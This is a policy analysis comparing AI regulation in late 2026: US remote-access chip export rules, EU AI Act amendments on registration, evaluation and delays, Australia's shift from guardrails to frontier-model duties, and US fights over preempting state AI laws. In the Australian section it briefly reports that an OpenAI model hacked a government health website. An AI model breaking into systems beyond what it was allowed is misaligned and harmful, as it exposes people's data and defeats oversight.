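In November 2026 the department looked again at who was renting computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies barred from buying the most advanced American chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries. The department's 132-page rule, published during the Nvidia scandal, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence.

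The rule revives some of the January 2024 proposal in a different way. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) says exporters should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, as evidence that the exporters do not know of a forbidden use. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. These records should show who is using a chip, and the Chip Security Act would help officials locate it.

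But much of the 2024 proposal is still missing. The new licences apply to chips sent abroad, so they do not make a cloud provider identify a foreign customer who rents servers inside the United States. The checks target companies from particular countries and would not catch a hacker from elsewhere. The rule requires monthly reports on some chip shipments to five countries, but these cover products and buyers and do not include the September proposal's questions about safety tests and the protection of model weights.

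The department issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and this also reduced industry's chances of stopping it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, three days after the department released the text. Companies could not formally comment on a draft and wait for the next election.

The same administration that had let the low-cost reports lapse was now imposing a rule that could cost firms sales, so dislike of burdens on industry cannot fully explain its earlier choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes strong pressure from both parties in Congress after the Nvidia scandal. The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a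 split between agencies.

Opponents may still have a good legal argument. The department previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and asked Congress for a new law to control the practice. Congress has not passed one, so WilmerHale doubts that the department has authority for every part of the rule. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February, 90 days after the rule took effect, if they want to continue.

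## The European Union: registration, outside evaluation and postponed duties

Most of the American measures were still bills or draft rules when industry objected. The European Union's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but many of its duties had yet to start, so companies could still ask for these to be removed or postponed. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a final version that took effect on 27 July 2026. They gave companies a long delay but refused to abolish a registration duty that would cost about €100 per company.

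### How a company exempts its own system

The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some have sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Others are part of products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

A system for a sensitive use can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether this exception applies. It must then:

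1. write down its assessment before putting the system on the market;
2. enter the system in a public EU database;
3. give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it.

Suppose a company sells recruiters a program that puts job applications into a standard format. The company could reasonably call this preparatory work, but if the program also ranks the applicants, the exception probably does not apply. An authority that suspects a mistake can ask for the assessment, but it first has to know that the program exists, and the database is meant to provide that information.

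Companies have a financial reason to decide in their own favour. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, complying with the high-risk rules would cost a company that follows standard business procedures at most about €10,000. Some systems would also need outside verification, which would cost €3,000 to €7,500.

### The saving from abolishing registration

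The Commission proposed to abolish the second step. Its staff estimated that registration would take a company no more than two and a half hours on average, including the time to read the requirements. At €40 an hour, this comes to €100. They then estimated how many companies would have to register:

| Step in the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| EU companies with at least ten employees that use AI | 222,750 |
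| A third of these also develop AI | 74,250 |
| 10 per cent of the developers have a high-risk system | 7,425 |
| At most 20 per cent of those could claim the exception | 1,485 |
| Total saving at €100 each | €148,500 a year |

Several of these figures are guesses. The count also leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees and foreign companies that sell in the EU. But even if all 7,425 companies in the third row claimed the exception, registration would cost them a combined €742,500 a year. The staff expected the whole AI package to save between €297 million and €433 million a year, so registration accounted for at most one two-thousandth of the total.

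The staff considered the burden unjustified because the exempted systems did not pose a significant risk. That is true only if each company has judged its own system correctly, and the public entry would let other people question those judgments.

Industry had asked for the change. The German AI association KIBV (2026) wrote that removing this registration duty directly responded to a position it had advocated. An association has a reason to claim credit, but the Commission's staff confirm that some respondents to its call for evidence had complained about the burden. KIBV's side had reasonable arguments. Companies still had to keep their assessments and show them to authorities, and customers might misunderstand a company's entry in a database of high-risk systems.

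Public bodies and campaigners opposed the removal. In January 2026 the EU's data protection board and supervisor warned that it would tempt companies to wrongly claim the exception to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also thought the projected savings marginal, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, a letter from civil society groups, called the Commission's estimated saving of €100 per company "severely disproportionate" to the damage.

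### A shorter form in the final law

By mid-April 2026, both Parliament and the Council had adopted positions that restored the registration duty, as EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) records. Legislators kept the duty in the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and in its introductory text they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". In this comparison, that counts as official acceptance of the measure itself.

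They did shorten the form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that they deleted two of the form's nine items: a short summary of why the company considers its system not to be high-risk, and the list of EU countries where the system is on the market. Companies must still state which legal conditions for the exception they rely on.

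In the example, the database would show that the company claims its program does only preparatory work, but not how it reached that conclusion. A Portuguese official could not tell from the entry whether employers in Portugal were using the program. The official could ask the company for its assessment, but job applicants and journalists have no such right. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* welcomed the decision to keep the duty but warned that people affected by these systems would find it harder to check whether companies had classified them correctly.

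The two deletions can save little. If each item on the form took the same time, a company would save about €22, and all 1,485 companies together about €33,000 a year. The summary would have been quick to write, because companies must prepare the full assessment anyway. The legislators justified the shorter form as more proportionate but did not say who had asked for it.

The duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems now start then.

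### Outside evaluation in the Code of Practice

Registration relies on a company's own judgement of its system. For the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots, the EU has also asked for tests by outside evaluators. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these evaluators test the model itself, for example by trying to make it explain how to build a weapon.

The request is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for these models. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and it was published on 10 July 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

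The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, contained 16 commitments that applied only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones (Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). One was to obtain independent assessments of a model's systemic risks, including tests of the model, before putting it on the market. The final Code moved outside evaluation to an appendix and specified model tests, which are narrower than a full risk assessment.

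The final text also exempts developers from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The second exception addresses the shortage of experts that American associations cited against audits. It is narrower than dropping the requirement, because the developer must first search for an evaluator. But a developer that offered poor pay or unreasonable conditions might find nobody and go ahead without an outside test.

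### What access the model developers had

The Commission says that independent experts worked with many kinds of stakeholders to draft the Code of Practice. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a critical commentary in Tech Policy Press, agrees that the process was unusually broad, but says that the leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

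Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against privileged corporate access to EU policymaking, investigated the drafting of the Code and concluded that large technology companies had weakened it. Its *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports the group's finding that the companies had structural advantages in the drafting. She adds that the US mission to the EU also objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission.

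The Commission was open about wanting companies to find the Code acceptable. In July 2025, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that stakeholders had helped design the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs", and she urged developers to sign it (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). Because the Code was voluntary, companies could bargain by threatening not to sign.

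There is fairly strong evidence that access was unequal, but much weaker evidence that this changed the part about outside evaluation. Meta's paper shows what the company thought of the draft as a whole, but the quoted passages do not mention outside tests. The experts could have narrowed the part about outside evaluation because they agreed that evaluators were scarce, or to make the Code shorter.

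Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the request for outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

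The Omnibus later made the Code slightly less useful to a future Commission by removing the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval.

### The request for a pause

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. CCIA's European office had called for a pause the week before. The Commission replied that it would not delay enforcement at that time.

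Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. In the meantime, many member states had missed the 2 August deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed the 31 August deadline to deliver technical standards for high-risk systems. In October, the heads of the EU's national governments had also called for simpler digital rules. The Commission may have become more willing to listen to companies, but it also had reasons for a delay that it had lacked in early July.

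The missing standards were a serious problem. The Act states its requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and standards turn these requirements into tests and procedures. Companies do not have to use the standards, but authorities presume that a company following them complies with the Act. In some cases, standards also let a company assess its own system and avoid paying an outside body.

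In October 2025, EAIF (2025), an association that represents AI start-ups and other small firms, pointed out that standards completed in the first half of 2026 would leave companies only a couple of months to apply them before the rules began in August. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out what a vague requirement means, but small ones often cannot. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late, and were still a draft when the Omnibus became law in July 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*).

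### How much the missing standards would cost

The Commission's staff estimated that applying the rules without standards would raise companies' compliance costs by an average of 34 per cent. They put the total increase at €68 million to €204 million a year.

The estimate comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. Only 44 responded, and they chose which questions to answer. Of those who answered the question on costs, 20 per cent expected their costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure.

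The staff did not show how they calculated the average of 34 per cent, but one can reproduce it by taking the middle of each range, counting "more than 80" as 80, and assuming that companies giving no figure expected no increase. Without those companies, the average would be about 57 per cent. On the other hand, companies worried about costs may have been more likely to respond, and a company that wants a delay has a reason to give a high number.

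Even the lower figure is large enough to take seriously, but the calculation covers only companies' savings and omits any harm the high-risk rules would have prevented during the delay.

### Why the standards were late, and who wrote them

The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023, before the Act was final. It updated its request to match the final text only in June 2025, about two months before the deadline. The late update explains only part of the delay, because the committee had known the final text for a year by then. The subject was also new, and experts from many countries have to agree on European standards, which takes time.

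Companies played a large part in that work. Many of the experts that national standards bodies send to the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC are company employees. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies.

This creates a conflict of interest. The companies that must follow a standard help write it, and if they finish late, their industry can cite the delay as a reason to postpone the law. But this conflict does not show that anyone stalled on purpose. Companies also wanted the standards, because standards would make compliance cheaper and more predictable. A committee without company members would have known less about how AI systems work.

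Companies were not responsible for member states' failure to name their authorities, without which a company might have struggled to find an approved body to check its product. The delay therefore had a good explanation apart from lobbying, unlike the proposal to abolish registration. Public authorities as well as businesses had complained about the timetable. The main opposition to the delay came from NGOs, some standards bodies and some citizens, who argued that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

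### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards or other support were ready, and by a final date at the latest. KIBV welcomed this approach. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead and changed several other parts of the proposal.

| Duty | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that companies have exempted | Abolish | Keep, with two fewer items |
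| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, originally due in August 2026 | Start when support is ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products, originally due in August 2027 | Start when support is ready, after a longer transition | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Teaching staff about AI | Governments encourage companies to do it | Companies must take measures, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
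| Marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market | Comply by February 2027 | Comply by 2 December 2026 |

The fixed dates are less strict than they look. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) described a delay of up to 16 months for the high-risk rules. For sensitive uses, the legislators gave companies the full 16 months, even if the standards arrive sooner. In return, everyone knows when the rules begin, and companies can no longer extend the delay under the law by slowing work on the standards.

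But the original date in August 2026 was fixed too, and the legislators moved it. In written comments published by the Council of the European Union, one member state wanted guidance to be available at least six months before the rules start. The final law says only that the Commission should have support in place "in due time". If that support is late again, companies could make the same argument in 2027.

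Parliament and the Council made the staff-training duty easier to meet but left it with companies. The Commission's staff had presented removing it from companies as one of the package's largest savings, assuming that it cost each company using AI up to €1,000 a year, or €223 million in total. The legislators also shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four, although businesses had complained about having to add the marking technology to existing systems.

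Industry therefore got most of what it wanted on timing, where standards bodies and governments had clearly failed to prepare, but less where the Commission wanted to remove a duty. The €100 estimate probably helped the defenders of registration, because the Commission could point to almost no saving when its own data protection advisers objected.

For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without ever meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but private employers and banks could keep using older versions after that date.

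## Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia dropped its proposed duties for high-risk AI before anyone had drafted a bill, whereas the European Union postponed similar duties that were already law. The Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, after concluding that voluntary promises were not enough. In December 2025 it decided to rely on existing laws instead. Eleven months later, after an OpenAI model had broken into a government website, the government announced a different set of mandatory rules for the most advanced models.

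### Why voluntary rules were not enough

In June 2023 the government asked the public how it should reduce the risks of AI. It received more than 500 submissions, according to Copyright Agency's *Government releases interim report on safe and responsible AI* (2024). At the time, Australia had only voluntary AI Ethics Principles from 2019 and general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection.

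The Australian government published its interim response on AI regulation on 17 January 2024. According to a law firm's summary, Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks and said it would seek to regulate instead of relying solely on voluntary commitments. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, said he had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI (iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*). But the government promised only to consider options for mandatory rules.

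Husic's Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out those options that September in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It reported wide agreement that voluntary guardrails and company promises were "insufficient to prevent harms occurring". It also warned that many existing laws applied to companies that used AI but not to those that developed it, and dealt with harm only after it had happened. The government had therefore clearly accepted the need for binding rules, but it was less committed to the ten guardrails themselves, because it was still asking which ones to add or remove.

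The guardrails would have applied to developers and users of high-risk systems. A program that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job would be high-risk, for example, but one that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably not be. The department also proposed to cover every general-purpose model. It offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that other laws could refer to, or passing a new AI Act with its own regulator.

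### Cheaper and dearer guardrails

The table lists the guardrails roughly from least to most expensive. The last column is a rough judgement based on the work the department described, not an official estimate.

| Guardrail (official number) | Main work for a company | Likely compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about AI (6) | Write notices and label AI-generated content | Low for notices, higher for labels |
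| Keep records (9) | Describe the system's design, data, tests and risks | Low if the company already documents its work |
| Share information with suppliers and customers (8) | Explain how the system works and report failures to its developer | Low, but may expose trade secrets |
| Be accountable (1) | Assign responsibilities, train staff, publish the process | Low to moderate |
| Test and monitor (4) | Test before release and check performance afterwards | Moderate, but high for general-purpose models |
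| Manage risks (2) | Identify possible harms and reduce them | Moderate |
| Handle complaints (7) | Review decisions that people challenge | Depends on the number of complaints |
| Prove compliance (10) | Assess the system before sale and periodically afterwards | Moderate, but higher with an outside assessor |
| Control data (3) | Trace sources and check for bias and unlawful material | High for large collections of data |
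| Allow human control (5) | Have qualified staff who can understand the system and step in | High if the company must redesign the system or hire people |

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen 10,000 job applicants a year (all figures here are invented). It tells applicants about the program by adding a sentence to the application form. If 2 per cent of applicants challenge the result and each review takes half an hour at A$60 an hour, the reviews cost A$6,000 a year. If an employee on A$100,000 a year must also spend half their time overseeing the program, that adds A$50,000.

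The department described the guardrails without giving a dollar figure for any of them. It acknowledged that record-keeping could be "a major compliance burden", especially for small and medium-sized firms, and suggested letting those firms keep less detailed documents. The guardrails drew on the EU's Act, so a rough comparison is the European Commission's estimate of at most about €10,000 per company, excluding any outside verification.

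Some objections to the proposal's breadth were reasonable. The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, a definition that could cover a small free model as well as the most powerful ones. Outside industry, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* also raised concerns about how the proposal defined high-risk AI. ITIF's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) argued that without clear goals for each sector, companies might pay for generic tests that missed the real dangers.

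These objections barely apply to a notice telling people that they are dealing with AI. The government could have required such notices first and taken more time over the other guardrails. But it proposed them all as a package, and the low-cost ones were abandoned along with the expensive ones.

### The Productivity Commission's advice to pause

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic research and advisory body, published an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). Its draft recommendations, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2025) reproduces, call for the government to stop work on mandatory guardrails until it has finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. They would also make AI-specific regulation "a last resort", for use only where the government could not adapt existing rules well enough and rules covering all technologies were not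 feasible.

The Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over the next decade and raise labour productivity by 4.3 per cent, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. These figures cover AI as a whole, so they cannot show whether the guardrails were worth their cost. If the guardrails reduced the gain by 1 per cent, Australia would lose A$1.16 billion over the decade, before counting any harm they prevented. But the department had argued that low public trust was slowing AI adoption, so guardrails that increased trust could make the gain larger.

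The Commission and the department disagreed mainly about what to do during the reviews. The department had already identified gaps. The government had set aside A$4.2 million in its 2024–25 budget to clarify and strengthen existing laws, with reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law. Waiting for the reviews could avoid duplicate rules, but would leave people without the proposed protections in the meantime.

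In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, agreed with the Commission that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, and it preferred targeted laws to a comprehensive AI Act. But it opposed the pause and wanted work on the guardrails to continue "as a priority" because the technology was changing so quickly. The Gradient Institute (2025), a research organisation, criticised the Commission's AI recommendations as "not about AI".

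There is some evidence that the Productivity Commission reached its view independently. It commented on the guardrails in 2024, before the 2025 inquiry, in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings*, which emphasised AI's potential to raise productivity. The Law Council's partial agreement also shows that the preference for existing law was not just an industry position.

The Commission is independent, but it is not neutral between every public goal. Its main concern is economic performance, so it was likely to notice the cost of regulation. Companies may also have influenced its reasoning through their submissions, but its agreement with industry does not by itself show that they did.

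### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes its promise that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". According to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the government would not introduce a separate AI Act or mandate the proposed guardrails. The law firm thought this light approach was meant to speed up investment and innovation.

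The Commission had recommended a pause, and some reports described the plan as a pause. But the government did not wait for the Commission's final report. The Commission published it on 19 December and repeated that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort (Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*).

The plan was close to the first of the department's three options, but without the guardrails. In 2024 the department had warned that even with guardrails, amending laws one by one would probably worsen gaps and inconsistencies. Amending laws this way could also raise costs for companies working in several sectors, since each sector might have different requirements. Relying on existing law was therefore not necessarily the cheapest choice for business.

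The government did create an AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists its tasks as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. These tasks could help regulators notice a problem, but they placed no duty on companies. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reported that the institute was still recruiting in March 2026. By then the government had scrapped its proposal for a permanent advisory body of AI experts.

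### Who persuaded the government

Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had "given business what it wants", and that it also appeared to be partly meeting unions' demands that workers be central to the introduction of AI. His article is evidence that the result suited business, but not that any particular association caused it.

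Three associations had a clear interest in the outcome. The Tech Council of Australia represents technology companies, the Business Council of Australia represents large companies in general, and DIGI represents online platforms. The department cited the Tech Council's 2023 submission when it wrote that industry needed "clarity and certainty" about how the government would regulate AI. Either mandatory guardrails or a firm decision against them could have provided that. The Tech Council's *TCA Summary* of the 2024 proposals began by noting that the government was meeting its earlier commitment.

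*Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024, about two weeks after the consultation closed. Even a close match between the plan and one association's submission would be weak evidence that the association influenced the plan, because the department and the Commission had both put forward the use of existing laws.

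The change of minister may have helped block the guardrails. Tim Ayres replaced Husic in May 2025, so the minister who had publicly promised guardrails no longer had to defend them. But Information Age reported that August that the government was still preparing to regulate AI, possibly through an AI Act. If that was right, the guardrails were still under consideration three months after Husic was replaced.

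Worries about productivity fit the timing better. Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* notes that the Commission published its advice shortly before an economic reform meeting called by the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Less than four months later, the government adopted an approach close to that advice. The Commission therefore probably influenced the decision, although the government's wish for investment could have led to it anyway.

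American trade policy may also have influenced Australian ministers. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and American companies made most of the leading general-purpose models. This gave the ministers a reason for caution, but it does not show that they changed the plan because of it.

Foreign governments had also weakened the rules that Australia had used as models. The department had drawn on the EU's AI Act, a Canadian bill and President Biden's executive order, and had argued that matching foreign rules would reduce companies' costs. By December 2025, the Canadian bill had lapsed, Trump had revoked the order and the European Commission had proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Australia could still have required simple notices, but a full set of guardrails would have brought less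 of the promised consistency with foreign rules.

### The return of mandatory rules in 2026

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI, which built on the government's existing expectations for data centres (Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*). He confirmed in a television interview that they would be mandatory. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

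Albanese still wanted AI companies to invest, but he now thought Australia could bargain with them. In his July speech he argued that the companies needed Australian land and energy, so the country could set conditions before they built. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor said the office would create "more bureaucracy", while the Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that it would have no statutory powers, SBS reported.

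In September the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the information it reached was not sensitive personal data. The site held health information and included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and inadequately disclosed.

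On 10 November the government announced six mandatory duties for companies with the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets them out, and they differ considerably from the 2024 guardrails.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk systems, and developers and users of general-purpose models | Companies with the most advanced models |
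| Outside check | Optional, since developers might assess themselves | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Serious incidents | Users of AI systems tell the developer | Companies quickly tell the government |
| Telling people about AI | Required | Not among the six duties |
| Letting people challenge decisions | Required | Not among the six duties |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one | A new regulator with "significant penalties" |

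The new duties are stricter on outside evaluation and incident reports, but they cover far fewer companies. They would not require an ordinary employer to tell applicants that software had screened them, although this was one of the cheapest measures in the 2024 proposal. The hacking incident probably explains this emphasis, because it exposed the danger of powerful models and late disclosure but had nothing to do with recruitment or credit decisions. Albanese had announced the standards in July, before the public knew about the hack, so the incident does not fully explain the return to mandatory rules.

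The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the incident. One was to consider making it compulsory to report, by a deadline, AI systems that misbehave or carry out cyberattacks. Another was to explore legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Such protections could reduce the commercial damage from reporting, which might otherwise deter companies. The review also recommended a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

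The November announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which models count as the most advanced. Piper Alderman expects further consultation on the details. Companies that accept the duties in principle could still weaken them by winning a high threshold or a narrow definition of an incident.

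## The campaign to override state AI laws from Washington

Australia's federal government could end its guardrails by not writing them into law, but in the United States, individual states pass many of the AI rules. A company that dislikes those rules has to fight them state by state unless a federal law overrides them. From early 2025, trade associations, developers and investors asked Washington for such a law. By December 2026 Congress had not passed one, and the Democratic sponsor of the leading House bill was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

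### How one clause can remove many laws

An association that wanted to remove the audit clause from Illinois's SB 315 had to argue about audits with people who had read the clause. A federal ban on state AI rules could cancel the clause without mentioning audits, along with California's incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline. Members of Congress would vote on the ban, not the state officials who had accepted those measures. They would debate whether companies should face one set of rules or fifty, and nobody would have to show that any particular measure cost too much.

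How much state AI law would disappear depends on the kind of preemption. Under "floor" preemption, federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, gives the Clean Air Act as a model. "Ceiling" preemption bars states from exceeding the federal standard. A moratorium stops states from regulating, whether or not a federal rule replaces theirs.

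Suppose Congress required companies to report serious AI incidents within 15 days. If that rule were a floor, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline, but if it were a ceiling, companies everywhere would have 15 days. Under a moratorium with no federal rule, they might not have to report at all. Congress replaced state rules with national ones for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. But it has almost never overridden state laws without replacing them, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

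### TechNet's request and the argument about conflicting rules

In the first half of 2025, companies and associations sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. TechNet proposed "a moratorium on state legislation" about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, though on different terms. For example, OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" national framework, while Google wanted a unified one focused on national security. Obsolete found no request to override state laws in the submissions from Microsoft and Anthropic.

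The industry mainly argued that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state rules. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, an average of 2.6 new laws per state. It warns that a firm might have to certify one model for California and another for New York. If employees in several states used the same tool, obeying one state's law might mean breaking another's.

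CCIA did not name two laws that conflict in this way. When Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for an example, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. A company can still obey all the laws at once, even if their definitions differ. Colorado's requirement that companies keep hiring data appears to conflict with California's law letting people have their data deleted, but the California law exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

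The patchwork argument is even weaker for laws on frontier developers, because New York and Illinois took most of their text from California's SB 53. More than 130 civil society groups wrote in a letter that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting", according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

Even small differences between state laws cost companies money, because lawyers have to check each law. A large developer can usually follow the strictest version everywhere, but a small firm that sells hiring software in 50 states has a stronger complaint. Companies also have to plan for laws that states have not yet passed, and three similar laws in 2026 do not guarantee similar ones in 2030.

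### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Stop states from regulating AI, later only those that took new federal money | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge laws in court and withhold some broadband money | States went on passing laws |
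| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress to stop states regulating AI development | No law by December 2026 |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Override state laws for three years | Sponsors replaced it with a new bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban new state duties on three subjects | Sponsor began rewriting it |

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a Republican budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision of such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tied the moratorium to $500 million of new money for broadband. A state that took any of this money and kept regulating AI would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund.

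The moratorium was weakest in the states most likely to pass safety laws. Montana's share of the fund equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, but New York's equalled only 0.3 per cent, so New York could have refused the new money at little cost.

The moratorium was also so broad that it drew opposition from people with no interest in frontier models. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that it would probably override more than 200 state laws. Forty state attorneys general warned that it would cancel protections against deepfakes and automated phone scams. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that most Republican governors opposed it.

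Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* lists TechNet among the industry groups arguing that a pause on state AI laws would help Congress build a national framework. Cruz tried to save the moratorium through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The deal would have shortened it to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, saying that Congress had failed to pass its own protections while the states had succeeded. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

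Hung (2026), in a law journal article, calls this a clear rejection of the moratorium. But the margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. He claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours earlier it had looked as if the moratorium might survive.

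By late 2025, President Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce were supporting another moratorium, through either the defence bill or an executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed a Justice Department task force to fight state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on the courts and on how badly states needed the money. New York, Connecticut and Illinois enacted AI laws in the next seven months.

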